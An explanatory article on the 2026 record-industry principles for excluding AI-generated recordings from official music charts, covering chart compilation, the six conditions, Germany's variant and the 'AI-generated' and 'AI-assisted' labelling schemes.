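# The 2026 Plan to Keep AI-Generated Tracks off the Music Charts

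## How music charts work and how AI-made songs reach them

An official music chart ranks recordings by how much people in a country buy and stream them, normally once a week, under rules that the country's music industry recognises. The people drafting those rules had little reason to ask whether a person had made a recording until generative AI services such as Suno and Udio began turning typed descriptions into finished songs with vocals and instruments. On 29 July 2026, eleven music companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed six conditions that a recording developed with such a service should meet before it can chart. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* printed all six. IFPI, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies worldwide, adopted them a day later.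 How well the conditions can work depends on what chart compilers can see about a song and at which points someone can stop it from reaching the chart.

### Who compiles the charts

In Australia, the record companies' trade body, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), compiles the charts. Its charts department handles the weekly work, a committee directs changes to the rules, and the ARIA board makes the final decision in disputes. In Britain, the charts are compiled by Official Charts, a company that record labels, retailers and digital services jointly own and whose rules they agree. Official Charts says it covers over 99% of British singles consumption, using daily data from 8,000 sources.

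Billboard, a trade publication, owns the best-known American charts, including the Hot 100 for songs and the Billboard 200 for albums, and decides what may chart. Luminate, an independent data company, supplies the data and does the calculations. More than 500 shops, streaming services and measurement firms report to it, according to Luminate's *Methodology FAQs*. Billboard's control over eligibility matters for the July proposal because a record-industry body can write rules for a chart that it or its members run, but can only ask Billboard to follow them.

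### From a stream to a chart position

ARIA (2026) describes its weekly chart process in a public Code of Practice. The process begins when a label or independent artist submits a form telling ARIA which title to track and for which charts. The form also gives a barcode for any physical product and an International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) for each recording. The ISRC lets a computer match plays on different services to the same track. Without this request, a title cannot enter most ARIA charts, however many people play it. Applicants do not have to be ARIA members.

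Shops and streaming services then send ARIA their files for the week, which runs from Friday to Thursday, by 10.30 on the Friday morning after it ends. ARIA checks the files for corruption and manipulation. A suspicious number of sales of one album at one shop may have a good explanation, such as a signing by the band, and labels have to notify ARIA of such events in advance. If nobody can explain the pattern, ARIA removes the odd sales or streams, or the whole file if it cannot separate them. Physical album sales come from a sample of shops, so ARIA weights them against wholesale shipments. It also scales up the figures of any streaming service that could not deliver the full week in time. ARIA describes the published result as an approximation.

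Luminate also filters plays. It counts only those by logged-in users, ignores very short ones, and caps how many of one person's plays of a track count. But getting into its database takes less effort than filling in ARIA's form. RouteNote, a company that delivers independent artists' music to streaming services, explains that those services automatically send Luminate much of the necessary information. Luminate can therefore count a song's plays in the United States even if its maker never applies for a chart place.

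The last step converts streams into the equivalent of sales. Stereogum dates the arrival of streams in Billboard's album charts to November 2014, and the extra weight for paid streams to 2018. Since the charts dated 17 January 2026, one album unit has meant one album sold, or 1,000 streams by paying subscribers, or 2,500 streams on free services with advertising. Suppose an album sells 500 copies in a week and its songs draw 2 million paid and 1.5 million ad-supported streams:

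500 + (2,000,000 ÷ 1,000) + (1,500,000 ÷ 2,500) = 500 + 2,000 + 600 = 3,100 units

Under the previous ratios, 1,250 paid or 3,750 ad-supported streams made one unit (Music Business Worldwide, *On-demand streams to count more under Billboard’s new method*), so the same week would have yielded 2,500 units. In November, Houghton (2026) reported in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts,YouTube Returns* that Billboard will change the ratios again, counting one paid stream as much as 1.5 free ones. If a unit still takes 1,000 paid streams, the album in the example rises to 3,500 units. YouTube plays, absent from Billboard's charts throughout 2026, will count again from 1 January 2027.

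Song charts have their own formulas. In Britain, 100 paid streams or 600 ad-funded streams count as one single sold, and the Hot 100 also counts a song's radio audience. A chart position is a measurement, but it depends on decisions about how much each kind of listening counts, so the same listening can produce different totals under different formulas.

### Rules about what counts

Chart compilers also exclude some sales. Under ARIA's code, an album sold with a concert ticket counts if fans can also buy the ticket alone for less, such as $50 instead of $60. If fans can only get the ticket with the album, the album doesn't count, whatever the price. If a customer buys four vinyl copies of the same record at once, ARIA counts only one, whenever the shop's data allow it. Billboard also has rules on bundles, and Luminate's *About the Charts* gives the default for cases the rules don't address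 as "if it's not covered, it's not eligible."

Those rules all try to stop a count from overstating real demand, but a rule that Britain introduced in July 2017 was meant to make room for new acts. Well-known artists were filling the singles chart with tracks from new albums, so Official Charts' *New rules to be introduced to the Official Singles Chart* announced that only an artist's three most popular songs could appear in the top 100. The compiler left out the artist's other songs even if enough people were streaming them to earn a place.

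In 2017, British charts partly gave up the principle that a chart should only report what people play, when they limited each artist to three songs. That precedent is relevant to any AI rule, because an obvious objection to such a rule rests on the same principle. It is only a partial precedent, since the limit restricted how many places an artist could hold, regardless of how the songs were made.

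### What a chart place brings

One benefit of a high chart position is publicity. BBC Radio 1 broadcasts the British chart live every Friday, and since 2011 the Official Charts Company has given a Number 1 Award, which artists and labels can use in publicity photos. In Australia, honours are more closely tied to the rules. When it announced its AI policy in August, ARIA (2026) warned that a recording it finds ineligible may lose its chart position, its number-one award and any accreditation (gold starts at 35,000 units, platinum at 70,000), and cannot compete for an ARIA Award.

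The same announcement called on radio stations to adopt similar rules. ARIA evidently thinks a chart ban is not enough if broadcasters keep playing the song. In the United States, radio play also counts toward the Hot 100, so the airplay that follows a good chart debut helps the song's later ranking.

Some charts are much harder to enter than others. In 2022 the average British number-one single drew over 7.3 million streams a week, and the average top 40 song drew 1.7 million. But the Official Charts Company publishes more than 50 charts, many for a single genre or format, and ARIA and Billboard also have specialist charts. These cover less of the market, so a track needs far fewer plays or sales to enter one, and a headline saying it "charted" may not make clear which kind of chart it entered.

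### From a prompt to a streaming service

Suno and Udio each run a model trained on a large body of recorded music. In the simplest case, the user types a description such as "slow country ballad about a closed factory, male voice", and the service generates the lyrics, vocals and accompaniment. A full song takes minutes, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple Music sees AI music surge while listeners skip it*. Users who want more control can supply their own lyrics, start from a tune they have recorded, regenerate a weak verse or ask for a longer ending. Some then edit the audio in studio software or have a human singer replace the vocal. Two songs from the same service can therefore contain very different amounts of human work, and the finished audio file has no record of this that a listener could read.

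If the service allows downloads, the user can save the song as an ordinary audio file. The big streaming services generally do not take music directly from individual artists, so the user goes through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to many services at once for a fee or a share of the income. The user uploads the file with a title, an artist name and a cover image. The distributor assigns an ISRC if the track lacks one, then sends the track to the streaming services. The song can be on Spotify or Apple Music within days, and those services report its streams to the chart compilers.

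The distributor is the first company in the chain with both a reason and a chance to refuse AI-made songs. In April 2026 the French company Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which serves artists who release their own music, said that they automatically block tracks made wholly or partly with unlicensed AI services. Apple Music is less strict. It asks labels and distributors to disclose AI use, and AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* describes an in-house tool that Apple can use to check what they deliver.

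### How many there are, and how few people play them

The longest-running public count of AI-made tracks comes from Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris. In January 2025 it switched on software it had built to recognise fully AI-made tracks, and found about 10,000 new ones a day. By November, Deezer (2025) was reporting roughly 50,000 a day, or 34% of everything delivered to it. The daily count was 60,000 in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and almost 75,000 in April, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In June it reached nearly 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks outnumbered all other new tracks for the first time.

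*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release of 13 October, again gives nearly 90,000 tracks a day and more than half of deliveries on peak days. Either the growth has levelled off or Deezer had not updated the number. By then the running total had passed 42 million tracks.

Fully AI-made music accounts for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judges most of those streams to be fraudulent. The low share doesn't reflect listeners' preferences alone, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it credits such measures with holding the share down. Apple Music also reports a low share. Its vice president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple were entirely AI-made, but that they drew less than 0.5% of listening. Because so many tracks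 share so few plays, the typical AI upload never comes close to charting, and a chart rule is meant for the rare exceptions that do.

Many listeners have AI-made tracks without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% brought along a playlist with at least one fully AI-made track. In the survey itself, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in eight countries, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. These are different groups of people, so the gap is only indicative. In the same survey, 60% of streaming users said that fully AI-made tracks should not appear in the major charts alongside human-made music. Deezer has a commercial interest in these questions because it licenses its detection software to others, although a larger majority would have served that interest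 better.

### "AI slop"

Much of the press calls AI-made music "slop", a derogatory term for AI output that the speaker considers low-quality, careless and mass-produced. MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* reported that 44% of Deezer's daily uploads "are AI slop", applying the word to every fully AI-made track uploaded, including tracks the writer had not heard.

The word "slop" describes the flood of AI-made tracks with some justice, but it is useless to a chart compiler as a category because it combines how a track was made, whether it is any good, and why it was uploaded. Anyone would apply it to a batch of a thousand near-identical piano pieces that only bots will ever play. Listeners might disagree about a song with heartfelt lyrics by its uploader and a generated voice. Some tracks are also only partly AI-made. SubmitHub, a platform through which musicians pitch songs to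 playlists and blogs, ran its own detector over more than a million tracks released in July 2026. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that 23.2% were fully AI-generated and another 15.3% contained AI-made audio that people had then altered.

Listeners cannot reliably identify AI-generated songs by ear. In a blind test in Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of participants failed to tell two AI songs from a real one. The record industry's labelling standard is therefore based on which parts of a recording AI produced, so a track with a generated lead vocal counts as AI-generated however much listeners like it.

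## The July 2026 proposal and IFPI's adoption of it

The eleven companies proposed their six conditions to chart compilers around the world in a joint press release on 29 July 2026. The next day, IFPI (2026) announced that it had applied them to the charts it manages itself, which cover 28 countries, and that it was working with 24 national chart programmes to extend them. IFPI barely changed the text, and its adoption turned the record companies' request into a rule in countries as large as Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Indonesia.

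### The companies and their reasons

The eleven companies include the three "majors", Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group. The others are Believe; BMG, which belongs to the German media group Bertelsmann; Concord, a large American independent; HYBE, the South Korean company behind the group BTS; and four smaller labels, Dirty Hit, Glassnote Records, Mom+Pop Music and Partisan Records. Music Business Worldwide noted that their release did not mention IFPI or the American trade body, the RIAA. Both bodies had backed a voluntary scheme for labelling tracks as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" earlier in July. IFPI says it consulted its member companies on the chart principles, so it had probably settled its position before the coalition went public.

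The companies complained that many AI tracks come from tools that developers trained on artists' music without permission. RAMP's *Labels Propose Rules For AI-Related Recordings* also quotes their statement that such tracks are "commonly associated with streaming fraud". IFPI repeated the complaint about training the next day. It left out the sentence about fraud but still promised to keep fraudulently boosted tracks out of the charts.

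IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, gave a broader reason, saying that charts "do more than just track sales; they celebrate human artistry and endeavour". In an August statement carried by Fortune (2026), her counterpart at ARIA, Annabelle Herd, described the Australian charts as "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", but added that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music that ARIA exists to represent. Organisers can set entry conditions if a chart is a kind of prize, but if it is a measurement, leaving out AI songs that people really play makes it less accurate.

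The companies also have a commercial interest in the rule, since they sell licences to AI services. In Digital Trends' *The music industry wants AI slop kicked off the charts*, Shikhar Mehrotra argues that labels which sue some AI companies and sign deals with others want to control the terms of AI music rather than block it. The chart conditions fit that reading because they give musicians who want a hit a reason to choose a licensed service.

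### "Reason to believe"

The text opens with a formula that governs all six conditions. When artists have used a generative AI service to develop a recording, charts must leave it out "where there is reason to believe" that it falls short of any of these:

1. Any generative AI services behind the recording are "properly authorised and lawful".
2. The recording is "substantially human made".
3. It does not "raise manipulation concerns".
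4. It complies with the law, including the law on copyright, related rights and personality rights.
5. Releasing it does not breach the terms of the AI service.
6. Streaming platforms and similar services tell consumers about the use of AI, in line with any relevant legislation or industry labelling standard.

A compiler therefore has to leave out any recording that it has reason to believe fails even one of the six conditions. It doesn't need proof, and a missing label excludes a recording just as a cloned voice does.

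Small chances of error add up under such a rule. Suppose that a track which in fact meets every condition has a 5% chance of arousing unfounded suspicion on each one, and that these chances are independent. The chance of suspicion on at least one condition is then

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The 5% is an invented figure, and real suspicions would often overlap, which would lower the total. Still, a compiler that acts on weak evidence will wrongly exclude more artists under six conditions than under one.

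IFPI did not specify who has to hold the belief or what counts as a reason for it. A detector's score, a newspaper article or a complaint from a rival label might be enough. The text also contains no procedure, so the compiler does not have to ask the artist for an explanation, and there is no deadline or appeal. ARIA partly filled this gap for Australia's charts in August by letting artists contest an exclusion with evidence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

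The formula can also work in an artist's favour. It does not oblige compilers to investigate, and a compiler that never asks how artists made their recordings will seldom have reason to believe anything about them. According to IFPI's own summary, however, a recording "will only qualify for chart inclusion if it meets" the conditions on authorised services, human authorship and manipulation. Read literally, that puts the burden of proof on the artist. If nobody knows which service generated the drums, the song stays out because the artist has not shown that the service was authorised. Under the full text, the same song gets in, because not knowing the service is no reason to believe it was unauthorised. National compilers that adopt the principles will have to choose between these readings.

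It is also unclear which recordings the principles cover. A band might generate a demo on Suno, learn the arrangement and record it with its own instruments. The finished track would contain no AI audio, but the band would arguably have "developed" it with AI. The text sets no minimum for AI use, so a recording with a single generated cymbal crash could also be covered.

### An authorised and lawful AI service

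To apply this condition, a chart compiler has to know which AI services an artist used and the legal status of each. A track's barcode, ISRC and stream counts don't provide this information. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) pointed out on the day of the proposal that artists and labels would have to name the specific tools as well as admit to using AI. The industry would also need a clearer guide to which tools are licensed. Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that have permission to use their training data, is one of the organisations working on such a guide.

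The same article takes "authorised" to mean fully licensed by the music industry, a test that only a small minority of services currently pass. IFPI did not define the word or state whether a service needs permission from one major label, all three, or also independent labels and songwriters' publishers. It is also unclear whether the permission has to cover the training of the model, the songs that users make with it, or both. If a service signs its first licence in June, a chart compiler still has to decide whether a song made on it in March qualifies.

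The condition covers every generative service behind a recording, so one unlicensed tool among five is enough to exclude a track.

### Substantially human made

Here a compiler would need to know who did what in the studio and have a way of measuring it, but IFPI provided no measure. A compiler could count the parts that people performed, calculate the proportion of the audio that came from a machine, or ask who made the important creative decisions. Each method would favour different songs. Kircelli (2026) observed in *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* that the lack of a definition may leave chart compilers to work out more detailed standards themselves.

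Chart compilers could use the industry's labelling scheme to decide which tracks qualify. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, reported that tracks with the "AI-generated" label are automatically disqualified from the charts. Many compilers may apply the "substantially human made" condition this way, but this rule is not among the six conditions. If ten musicians play behind a generated lead vocal, for example, the scheme classes the track as AI-generated because of the voice, but a compiler relying only on the words "substantially human made" could reasonably accept it. For Australia's charts, ARIA (2026) excludes any track with an AI lead vocal but accepts AI backing vocals behind a human lead.

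Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), a guest article published in August, objected that the new rules identify AI in recordings but ignore it in songwriting, and called this an unenforceable gap. A band could ask a chatbot for a melody and lyrics, perform them itself, and have a recording that is literally human made. A songwriter who spent a year on a song and then had Suno perform it would have a much weaker case that the recording was human made. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the charts. They have always ranked recordings rather than compositions, and performers have always had hits with songs that other people wrote. But if the aim is to celebrate human artistry, it is strange to consider only the performance and not the writing.

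### Manipulation concerns

Chart compilers already act against fake streams on any kind of song. ARIA, for example, removes suspicious plays and keeps the rest where it can separate them. The July principles are harsher on recordings that use AI, because a manipulation concern excludes the whole recording. A burst of bot traffic could therefore remove a song with AI-generated strings from the chart, while the same song recorded with real violinists would lose only the fake plays.

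The threshold is unusually low. A compiler must act if it has reason to believe that a recording raises concerns, even if it has not confirmed that they are justified. To establish what happened, it would need account-level data from the streaming services and would have to find out who arranged the plays. IFPI did not require that the artist be responsible, so a hostile stranger could in principle use a bot network to get an AI-assisted song excluded.

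The companies proposed a test of "stream or chart manipulation concerns". IFPI's summary keeps that phrase, but its full text has only "manipulation concerns", which might also cover other kinds of manipulation, such as altering someone's voice. Germany's industry body seems to have read it broadly, since its own rules mention manipulation of a track's content as well as its play count.

### Copyright and personality rights

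This condition requires a chart compiler to decide questions that normally go to a court. Copyright protects a song's melody and words. Related rights protect performers' performances and record producers' recordings. Personality rights protect a person's name, image and, in many countries, voice. A track can comply with some of these rights and infringe others. For example, someone might pay for a licence to cover a song and then release it with a generated voice that imitates a living singer without the singer's consent.

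IFPI did not specify which country's law applies. The Official MENA Chart covers thirteen countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and the same cloned voice could be lawful in one and unlawful in another. It also did not explain what a compiler should do while a lawsuit is pending. A record company can remove a competitor's song from the chart by filing a complaint if an accusation is enough to give "reason to believe", but if a judgment is required, the song will have finished its chart run years before the court decides.

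### The AI service's own terms

An AI company might allow only paying subscribers to release their songs commercially. To apply this condition, a compiler would have to know which plan the user had and which version of the terms was in force at the time. The text makes no exception for trivial breaches or for terms that a court might refuse to enforce.

Complete Music Update connects the condition to the "walled garden", an arrangement that the major labels favour, in which users can share AI-made songs only inside the service where they made them. If someone releases such a song on Spotify anyway, the condition keeps it off the charts. This applies even if the walled garden is fully licensed, because the song then meets the condition on authorised services but still fails this one. The condition also gives AI companies some influence over the charts, because a company can make its users'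 songs ineligible by changing its terms.

### Disclosure to listeners

The text requires that AI use be "appropriately signalled to consumers on downstream services", so a compiler would have to check what listeners can see. A private declaration to a distributor would not be enough. What listeners see depends on the platform. Spotify began testing AI tags in its song credits in April 2026, but shows them only where an artist has disclosed AI use through a label or distributor. Deezer tags tracks that its own detector flags. An artist who fully disclosed AI use could therefore still fail the requirement if a platform did not display the disclosure.

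IFPI did not specify how many platforms must show the information or how prominently. Its reference to "applicable" laws and labelling standards is also awkward because the industry's main standard is voluntary. Complete Music Update said the condition would make labelling less voluntary for anyone who hopes to chart.

The music lawyer Chris Castle, quoted by Houghton, sees this link between labels and charts as the plan's main achievement. He argues that the two initiatives together lay the foundations of a governance framework for recorded music, and that their data could also improve royalty payments and credits. If distributors supplied accurate information about AI use with each track, chart compilers would not have to investigate songs that were already hits. The argument is sound up to a point, but it relies on people declaring facts that may disqualify their tracks.

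### One track under all six conditions

An invented example shows how much depends on those declarations. A singer writes a song, records the lead vocal, and uses an unlicensed AI service to generate the drums, bass and guitars, on a paid plan that permits commercial release. She tells neither her distributor nor her listeners about the AI, and the song finds a real audience.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
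|---|---|---|
| Authorised and lawful service | Fails | The service has no licence from the music industry |
| Substantially human made | Unclear | She wrote and sang the song, but AI supplied every instrument |
| No manipulation concerns | Passes | Real people are streaming it in a normal pattern |
| Copyright and personality rights | Probably passes | The backing copies no existing recording and imitates nobody, though a dispute over the service's training data could raise doubts |
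| The service's own terms | Passes | Her plan permits commercial release |
| Disclosure to listeners | Fails | No label or credit mentions AI |

Either failure makes the song ineligible under the rules, but the chart compiler receives a title, an artist's name, an ISRC and a stream count, none of which indicates either failure. The song charts unless a detector, a journalist or a rival exposes it.

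If she labels the track, she meets the disclosure condition. But the label may prompt the compiler to ask which service she used, and if she answers truthfully, she loses a chart place she could have kept by staying silent. The principles' only penalty for concealment is exclusion, which she would also face if she told the truth, so they give her little reason to disclose it.

If she had used an authorised service and disclosed it, only the human-made condition would remain in doubt. ARIA treats a generated "key instrumental" part like a generated lead vocal, so in Australia her eligibility would depend on whether her drums, bass and guitars are key. A compiler elsewhere could decide that her voice and her song were enough to meet the condition. The same recording could then chart in one country and be ineligible in another, even though both apply the July principles.

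### Press accounts of a "ban"

Some headlines described the new rules as a ban on AI music. Schmahl's *AI Music Charts* ran under the headline "Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs", although the article limited the ban to songs made wholly by AI. Digital Trends had "AI slop" in its headline, but its article correctly said that the proposal would not ban AI music outright. It listed only three of the six conditions, as IFPI's own summary does, omitting those on disclosure, the AI service's terms and legal rights.

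The principles exclude recordings made entirely by AI, since these could not plausibly count as substantially human made. A recording of a human singer with AI-generated strings, or of a band with one verse of AI-generated backing vocals, can still qualify if it meets the other conditions. The principles apply only to charts, so a song that fails them can stay on Spotify, earn royalties and reach as many listeners as before, unless the streaming service has its own rules.

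For some musicians, however, the plan may be stricter than a ban on AI-generated music. If a producer plays nearly everything himself but generates one drum loop on an unlicensed service, his record fails the condition on authorised services, even though few people would call it AI-generated.

### Where the principles apply

IFPI published two lists with its announcement. The first contains the charts that it manages directly, where it says it has applied the principles:

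- **Latin America:** Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay.
- **Middle East and North Africa:** one chart for the whole region, one for North Africa, and national charts for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Besides those three countries, the programme covers Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia in North Africa, and Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman further east.
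- **Southeast Asia:** Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.
- **Sub-Saharan Africa:** South Africa.

The second list contains 24 national programmes that IFPI was still working with. Twenty-one are in Europe: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The others are in Australia, New Zealand and South Korea.

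The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada are on neither list. The first three have long been the world's largest markets for recorded music, so the plan began without the charts that matter most commercially. In its announcement, IFPI did not explain why the four countries were missing. Part of the reason is probably who controls the charts. Billboard publishes the main song charts in the United States and Canada and makes its own rules, and record labels only partly own Britain's Official Charts Company.

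Some press coverage overstated the rollout. Schmahl wrote that more than 20 official chart programmes, "including in the US", had already adopted similar rules. The number matches IFPI's second list, but that list includes no American chart and shows only where IFPI was seeking adoption in July, not whether any compiler has changed its rules.

### Germany's version

Germany's chart changed its rules on 30 July, the same day as IFPI's announcement. The research company GfK compiles the German charts for the Bundesverband Musikindustrie (BVMI), the national record industry association. BVMI (2026) published its own principles that day and a new description of how the chart works. The principles follow IFPI's in outline, but they fill several gaps and soften the consequences.

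Under the German rules, the developer of an authorised and lawful service must have trained it only on material covered by a valid licence, the rights holder's express consent or an exception in copyright law. The copyright exception makes this definition considerably wider than "licensed by the music industry". An AI company with no label deals could argue that the law allowed it to train on the labels' recordings, and if the argument succeeded, its users' songs could chart in Germany. The singer's unlicensed backing track in the example above would no longer fail automatically.

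BVMI also asks for more detailed disclosure than IFPI does. Artists have to explain how AI contributed to the composition, production, voice or sound design, and who bears creative responsibility. The German disclosure therefore covers songwriting, which Hypebot's guest author found missing from the international rules. A song with lyrics written by a chatbot would not necessarily be disqualified, because BVMI accepts AI as a supporting tool and set no limit on how much of a composition AI may generate.

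BVMI's consequences are less strict than IFPI's. Under IFPI's text, a suspect recording "must not" enter the chart. Under BVMI's, the use of AI "can" lead to exclusion, for instance if someone conceals it, if a service is unauthorised or if there are well-founded concerns about manipulation. The German chart can therefore overlook a minor fault, such as a label missing from one platform, which IFPI's wording does not allow. Its decisions are also harder to predict, because BVMI does not explain in its announcement how the chart will use this discretion.

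Public decisions of this kind are harder to find for Austria, Switzerland, France, South Korea and New Zealand, although a compiler can change its rules without announcing it. Complete Music Update expected most compilers to comply eventually, because record industry bodies own or have close ties to many of them, and others depend on record companies as customers. Germany's example suggests that the rules may still differ between countries even if compilers comply.

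## The labels "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

To apply the July principles, a chart compiler has to know how an artist made a recording. The music industry had proposed a way to collect that information less than three weeks earlier, on 10 July 2026, when eight organisations announced two labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". Streaming services could show these next to a track, like the mark for explicit lyrics. The scheme is voluntary, and its backers said it was meant to inform listeners. But ARIA (2026) has since adopted the same definitions in its chart rules, so in Australia the choice of label can determine whether a song charts.

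### Backers and definitions

IFPI and the RIAA led the project. Three of the other backers represent independent record companies: A2IM in the United States, IMPALA in Europe and WIN worldwide. The Grammys, SAG-AFTRA (an American union whose members include singers as well as actors) and the Human Artistry Campaign (a coalition of more than 180 creative organisations) also joined. The backers include no AI companies and none of the streaming services or distributors that would have to do most of the work.

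IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines both labels. A recording is AI-generated if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". IFPI's three examples are an AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, and music generated entirely from a prompt. A recording is AI-assisted if it was "created substantially by humans and expresses human creativity" but uses generative AI for "some expressive elements". Humans must also have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

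The suggested icon for AI-generated music is a black tile with "AI" in white capitals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. The icon for AI-assisted music is a white tile with "ai" in lower case. Both use the same two letters, so listeners would have to learn what the difference means.

The "AI-generated" label covers more than recordings made entirely by AI. IFPI told the public that the two labels separate "wholly AI recordings" from those in which artists used AI "in limited ways". A record with a generated lead vocal and ten human musicians fits neither description, but the definition groups it with songs made by typing one sentence, so listeners can't tell from the label which kind they are hearing.

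### Uses that need no label

IFPI did not publish a list of exempt uses, so artists have to work them out from the definitions. A track needs a label only if the AI is generative and contributes something expressive, so using software to remove tape hiss should not require one. The labels also do not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". If a band re-records its Suno demo with its own instruments, the new track needs no label, though the July principles may still cover it.

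Distributors disagree about how to label some of the smaller uses of AI. DistroKid, which serves independent artists, tells customers they need no AI credit for pitch correction or for AI-assisted mixing and mastering. Offstep places AI mixing and mastering in a category called "Human Created, AI-Assisted". Both companies use their own categories rather than IFPI's.

### Four recordings

A song that someone generates from a single prompt is AI-generated, even if they wrote a long and careful prompt or rejected fifty versions before choosing one, because the definition depends on what produced the recording.

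A generated lead vocal is enough on its own to make a recording AI-generated, the stricter class, even if human musicians play behind it. If a person sings the lead over human playing and AI supplies the backing singers, the recording is AI-assisted. The number of generated voices doesn't matter, so a recording with a generated choir of forty behind a human lead would probably still be AI-assisted.

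A human recording mastered with AI probably needs no label. Mastering is the last stage of production, in which an engineer adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix. Software that only makes those adjustments adds no notes or voices.

### A human performance in another voice

Voice conversion is harder to classify. A session singer records a song, and software replaces the sound of her voice with someone else's while keeping her melody, timing and phrasing. A person performed the lead vocal, as the AI-assisted label requires, but software generated the voice that listeners hear, which fits IFPI's example of an AI lead vocal about as well. Which label applies depends on whether "performance" means the act of singing or the resulting sound, and IFPI did not define the word.

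SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* for sound recordings describes a digital voice replica as a recognisable copy of an individual artist's voice, used "in lieu of the Artist actually performing". This definition doesn't settle the case, because a converted vocal could be a replica of the famous singer, who never sang, and still contain a real performance by the session singer. The RIAA's chairman, Mitch Glazier, has said that many fans are happy to hear AI music as long as they can tell when a real person is involved. That favours the AI-assisted label, although listeners may be wrong about which person they are hearing.

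The definitions also fit electronic music badly. A producer who programs every drum hit on a computer has not performed the drums in the usual sense. This doesn't matter if the track contains no generative AI. If the producer adds one generated vocal texture, the obvious label is "AI-assisted", but that label requires humans to have "performed" the primary instruments.

Some musicians would draw the boundary elsewhere. Anthony, in *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox*, objects to software that replaces a musician's timing and pitch with values a machine has chosen. His certification scheme rejects recordings with pitch correction, which DistroKid treats as an ordinary tool, but allows software that assists with mastering.

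### From the artist to the streaming service

An "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" label starts as an answer on a distributor's upload form. Label Engine, for example, explains in *Does this release contain any AI generated music?* that it asks about generative AI in the audio and artwork of every new release. The distributor then converts the answers into data and sends them to the streaming services with the audio.

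Most of the industry uses a data format from DDEX, a standards organisation founded in 2006. Its Electronic Release Notification is a structured message that lists a release's title, artists, contributors, ISRCs and terms of sale. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, version 4.3.1 added fields that let a distributor report that AI made all or part of a recording, or of one contribution to it.

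LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a technical guide from another distributor, gives the details. The artist chooses one of four answers about the recording, and LabelGrid converts it into one of three values:

| Artist's answer | Value in the message |
|---|---|
| No generative AI | None |
| A little help from AI | Partly |
| AI made a substantial part | Partly |
| AI made everything | All |

The two middle answers produce the same value, so a streaming service can't tell from that value whether AI supplied a faint backing vocal or the lead. The message can also credit AI with a single role, such as vocalist. A service could use these credits to work out the right label if they distinguish lead from backing vocals.

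The AI fields have no space for free text, and the credit for a generated part reads only "GenerativeAI", so they cannot show which AI service was used. Even with access to the whole message, a chart compiler would still not know whether the artist had used an authorised service.

### Apple's tags and Spotify's credits

Apple Music introduced its own system in March. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* lists four tags, for the recording, the composition, the artwork and the music video. Each applies when AI generated "a material portion" of that element. According to Alston's *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (2026), Apple told labels and distributors on 20 August that the tags were now compulsory and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in 2026. RouteNote pointed out that Apple has not set a percentage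 for "material".

Spotify's AI credits are optional. Spotify accepts them from a small group of distributors and displays them only in its mobile app. They cover only roles that AI performed completely, so a vocal that is half human and half generated gets no credit. Spotify warns in *AI Credits*, a help page for listeners, that the absence of a credit "doesn't mean AI wasn't used on a song".

The same four recordings would look different under each scheme:

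| Recording | Industry label (voluntary) | Apple tag (compulsory) | Spotify credit (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song from one prompt | AI-generated | Recording and composition | Lyrics, vocals, instruments, production |
| AI lead vocal, human playing | AI-generated | Recording | Vocals |
| Human lead vocal, AI backing singers | AI-assisted | Recording, if the backing is a "material portion" | Backing vocals |
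| Human recording, AI mastering | Probably none | Probably none | None |

Apple's scheme is the strictest about who must declare AI use, but it gives listeners less detail than IFPI's. Listeners who see "Made With AI" cannot tell from the label whether a person sang the lead vocal.

### The incentive to hide AI use

All three schemes depend on declarations from people who may lose listeners by making them. In TechRadar's *Apple Music is flagging AI slop before Spotify has even started*, the writer admits to skipping any song tagged as AI and expects record labels to avoid using the tags because they could lose streams. Youbeat (2026) mentions academic research in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when people had made it. The effect will vary with the audience. A July study by Luminate, cited by Hypebot guest author Steve Canfield, found that 38%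 of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested.

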